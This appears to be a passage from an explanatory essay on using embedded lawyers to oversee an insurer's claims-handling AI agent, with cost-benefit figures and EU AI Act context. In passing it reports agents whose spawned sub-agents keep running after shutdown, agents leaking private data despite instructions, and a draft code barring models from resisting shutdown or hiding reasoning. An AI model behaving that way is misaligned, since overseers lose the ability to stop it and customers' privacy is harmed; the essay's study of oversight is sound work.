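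A military strike is permanent, but a colleague can often restore a file or correct a draft that an agent got wrong. Reid and colleagues point out that this changes when an agent's actions reach outside its organisation. After an agent has made a binding commitment to another company or sent data to one, its own company cannot reverse the act alone and has to rely on the other side's cooperation, the contract or the courts. Advice before the act therefore matters most for contracts, payments and anything the agent sends outside the organisation.

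### An arrangement for a claims agent

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to handle home damage claims. The agent reads each claim, checks the policy, asks for documents, and pays or refuses. The insurer's lawyers report to its chief lawyer, not to the claims department, and have five jobs.

The advisers start by helping claims managers write standing rules. For example, the agent may pay claims below $5,000 by itself, but may not accuse a customer of fraud or ask one to sign away further rights. Software enforces the limits, so they don't depend on the agent following its instructions.

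Someone has to keep these rules current, and legal sign-off can delay updates. Guda and colleagues describe a lender where outdated identity checks continued because the new policy was still waiting for a person's approval. They propose treating the arrival of a new version as a warning that the old one may be out of date, and sending the affected cases to a person until someone approves the change.

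The lawyers also review the agent's plan when it is about to make many similar decisions. Suppose a storm damages 400 homes in one town, and the agent plans to refuse the claims because the policies exclude flood damage. If the wind broke the roofs and let the rain in, many of those refusals would be wrong. A lawyer who reads the plan can ask how the agent will tell wind damage from flood damage, which might prevent hundreds of bad refusals. A related problem is that risk assessors won't authorise an agent whose future activities nobody can list. Reid and colleagues raise plan approval as a possible answer but leave the question open.

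A lawyer reviews an individual case only if it falls outside the standing rules. Luo and Leon-Garcia describe a similar division for a purchasing agent, which places routine reorders on its own but must refer a multi-year exclusive contract to the procurement director. The director sees the proposed terms, the evidence about the supplier, the market analysis and the rule that triggered the review, and can approve, reject or modify the deal. An insurer's lawyer would need an equally complete file to review a case.

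The lawyer has four working hours to answer. If the lawyer misses that deadline, a refusal stays on hold, but a small payment for emergency repairs goes ahead, because a hole in a roof gets worse with delay and a wrong payment costs the insurer only a little money.

The lawyers can also stop the agent altogether. According to Reid and colleagues, this authority includes pausing the work, withdrawing the agent's access to tools, reversing actions still in preparation, and switching to manual processing. Any agents it has started can keep running unnoticed, so the shutdown has to reach those as well. As a backup, each agent can have a fixed lifespan.

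Finally, the lawyers read a random sample of the decisions that never reached them. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in completed work, why it happened, what evidence it was based on, and where someone could have intervened. Lawyers who can't do this without time pressure probably can't do it in an urgent case.

### Reviewer limits and planted errors

The arrangement would fail if agents escalated too many decisions. In a prototype that Luo and Leon-Garcia built, the purchasing system paused for human approval about nine times per run. A script approved every request because the demonstration tested the software, not human judgement. If a lawyer had spent 15 minutes on each request, a single run would have taken more than two hours of the lawyer's time.

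Reid and colleagues propose a maximum workload for each reviewer at each level of risk. When requests exceed it, the organisation must slow the process, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Suppose the insurer's two lawyers work a total of 16 hours a day and normally receive 40 cases a day. After a storm they receive 120. Without a limit, they would have eight minutes for each case and no time for the random sample. A limit would require the insurer to borrow lawyers or pause the agent's less urgent work, such as recovering money from other insurers.

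The same proposals include tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the agent. A lawyer who approves a refusal in 20 seconds can't have read the policy. But a lawyer could spend 15 minutes on the file and still miss the fault, so the insurer also needs to test the lawyers' judgement.

It can do this by planting invented claims with known legal faults and counting how many the lawyers stop. If they miss one, the software must cancel it before any money moves. Planting one a day would add about 2.5 per cent to the lawyers' cases. If they caught 14 of the 20 planted in the first month, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent, so a company would learn very little from a test lasting a few weeks. If they caught the same share of 250 planted claims over a year, the range would narrow to about 64 to 75 per cent.

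Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying old cases. Someone first works out the right answer without time pressure, and the insurer then measures how often reviewers reach it under their normal workload. Reid and colleagues also recommend reserving a share of decisions for people, because reviewers who only check an agent's answers may lose the skill to judge a claim themselves.

### Whether the arrangement pays

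The cost-benefit test from the discussion of delay can be applied to the escalated claims, using invented numbers:

- The agent decides 1,000 claims a day. After automated checks, five still contain a serious legal fault, and each fault does $2,000 of harm to the customer and the insurer together.
- The escalation rules send 40 claims a day to the lawyers, including three of the five faulty ones.
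- The lawyers stop 70 per cent of the faulty claims they see. They also stop 5 per cent of the sound ones, at a cost of $150 each.
- The two lawyers cost $2,400 a day, busy or idle, and upkeep of the rules costs $300.
- Delay costs $10 per escalated claim.

Of the claims escalated to the lawyers, 7.5 per cent are faulty, so the benefit per escalated claim is 0.075 × 0.7 × $2,000, or $105. The cost per escalated claim is about $84, made up of $7 for false alarms, $67.50 for the lawyers and the rules, and $10 for delay. The arrangement gains about $820 a day. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

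| Change | Benefit per escalated claim | Cost per escalated claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | $105 | $84 |
| Delay costs twice as much | $105 | $94 |
| Lawyers stop twice as many sound claims | $105 | $91 |
| Four faulty claims a day instead of five | $84 | $85 |
| Escalation rules find 30 per cent of faulty claims instead of 60 | $53 | $85 |
| Lawyers can only advise, and staff ignore half of the advice | $53 | $81 |

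Lawyers would still pay for themselves if the cost of delay or the number of false alarms doubled, but not if the share of faulty claims that reach them halved. Better automated checks also weaken the case for lawyers. If software left only four faulty claims a day, lawyers would cost slightly more than they save.

The share that reaches a lawyer is also the hardest figure to measure. If the lawyers sampled ten of the other 960 claims each day, they would come across one of the two missed faults about once every ten weeks. The insurer would learn faster by planting faulty claims before the escalation rules apply and counting how many reach a lawyer. The random sample is still worth reading because it can turn up kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

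Reviewing the storm plan is a safer investment. Suppose that one plan in 100 contains a misreading that would cause 400 wrong refusals. A lawyer who catches 70 per cent of these misreadings prevents $5,600 of harm per plan on average. Three hours of the lawyer's time cost $450, delaying 400 claims costs $4,000, and occasionally sending back a sound plan adds about $200. The total is about $4,650, so the review is worthwhile. If five plans in 100 contained such a misreading, the benefit would be $28,000 per plan.

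### Advice or a veto

The lawyers in this example can stop a claim, while American military lawyers can only advise. One reason for the difference is that wrongly holding back a strike can get soldiers killed, while wrongly holding a claim usually delays it by a few hours and annoys a customer.

Advice might still be better if the claims managers can tell good objections from bad ones. Suppose they follow 90 per cent of the lawyers' correct objections and only 30 per cent of the mistaken ones. With the other numbers unchanged, advice then does better than a veto only if a false alarm costs more than about $325.

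The case for giving the lawyer a veto is stronger when an act can't be undone but can be delayed. If the lawyer is wrong to hold back a letter, the insurer can send it tomorrow, but it can't take back a letter that wrongly accuses a customer of fraud. But delay can also do irreversible harm. A ceiling may collapse while the lawyer considers whether the policy covers the roof, so the lawyer should advise on urgent repairs but have no veto over them.

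A sensible compromise is to let the lawyer impose a hold that one named senior manager, outside the claims department, can lift by giving written reasons. The lawyer can then prevent a hasty mistake, but the manager makes the final decision and is accountable for the result.

### What law and company policy require

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I explicitly requires armed forces to make legal advisers available to commanders. The main laws and policies on AI agents call for human oversight but don't require a lawyer to provide it.

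Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Guda and colleagues explain that more autonomous systems need stronger oversight, and that overseers must be able to halt the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A lawyer or an experienced claims manager could qualify. The Act requires a second person only for some systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily features. Two people must normally confirm a match from those systems before anyone acts on it.

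These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as judging whether someone is creditworthy, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a lender that launches a credit agent in November 2027 could avoid the duties for years.

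The law might never cover the insurer's agent, because the Act's list includes assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not settling claims for damaged homes.

FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, first treated AI agents as a separate subject in its 2026 oversight report. Guda and colleagues quote FINRA's position that firms "remain responsible" for decisions influenced by generative AI. They describe limits on what agents can do as a "required supervisory consideration", but FINRA's annual reports don't create new legal requirements. Federal guidance for banks on managing model risk, revised in April 2026, excludes AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A lender that refuses credit must still give the applicant accurate reasons, whether or not it used an agent. It needs good records to do that, but no lawyer has to be present when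 the agent decides.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft released for public consultation in September 2026, sets out how the company's own models should behave. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that it bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. They must also fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A lawyer who stops an agent needs it to behave in all these ways, but a code for models can't put a lawyer in that role. Microsoft intends the draft to guide its models from 2027 onwards, as Revell reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026), so there is no evidence yet of how models trained on it behave.

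### Cover for bad decisions

One objection is that companies will use lawyers as cover. After a scandal, the insurer could say that lawyers had overseen its agent, much as a defender of the boat strikes mentioned the dozens of lawyers who had watched them. Staff might also write careless instructions because they expect a lawyer to catch the mistakes.

The second danger depends on how good the lawyers are. In the example, the escalation rules and the lawyers together stop about two of the five faulty claims a day, or 42 per cent. Customers would be worse off than with no lawyers only if carelessness raised the number of faulty claims by more than 70 per cent. If the lawyers stopped only 10 per cent, a rise of just over 11 per cent would leave customers worse off. A weak reviewer whom everyone trusts can therefore be worse than none. This is another reason to plant errors and tell the staff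 the results.

Records can make it harder for a company to use its lawyers as an excuse. If the insurer records whether a lawyer saw each claim, what the lawyer was shown and what they advised, it can't credibly say that lawyers reviewed the 96 per cent of claims that never reached them. Regulators could also refuse to lower a company's penalty for employing lawyers unless the company gave those lawyers the full facts and followed their advice.

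### Cautious or silent lawyers

Lawyers may also protect themselves. If a lawyer approves a refusal that a court later overturns, the approval is on record, but probably nobody will trace the harm from blocking a sound refusal. This encourages lawyers to object too often. Other lawyers may keep doubts to themselves, or share them only in conversation, because a written warning could help a customer sue the company.

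In the example, wrongly stopping sound claims costs much less than keeping quiet about faulty ones. The lawyers could stop nearly 20 per cent of the sound claims they see before the arrangement lost money, but it would already lose money if they kept quiet about one in five of the faults they noticed. A company should therefore worry more about silence, and could promise to cover any damages that result from advice its lawyers give in good faith. Planting sound claims along with faulty ones would show whether the lawyers had become too cautious.

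Confidentiality is harder to handle. American courts generally protect confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not business advice, and an embedded lawyer often gives both in the same conversation. In European competition investigations, communications with a company's own lawyers have no such protection. The agent can also leak what the lawyer tells it. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which agents summarising meetings disclosed private information roughly 40 per cent of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions. The lawyer should therefore tell the agent to hold the claim and request a roofer's report, but keep any opinion about the insurer's chances in court where the agent cannot access it.

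The insurer could keep the lawyer's analysis separate from a factual record of who reviewed each claim, what they saw and whether they stopped it. Auditors could then use the factual record without reading the legal advice. But a customer's lawyer could use it too, which would put an insurer that keeps good records at a disadvantage against one that keeps none. Requiring all insurers by law to keep this record would remove that disadvantage. The AI Act will require organisations to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but the logs do not have to show whether a lawyer saw the case.
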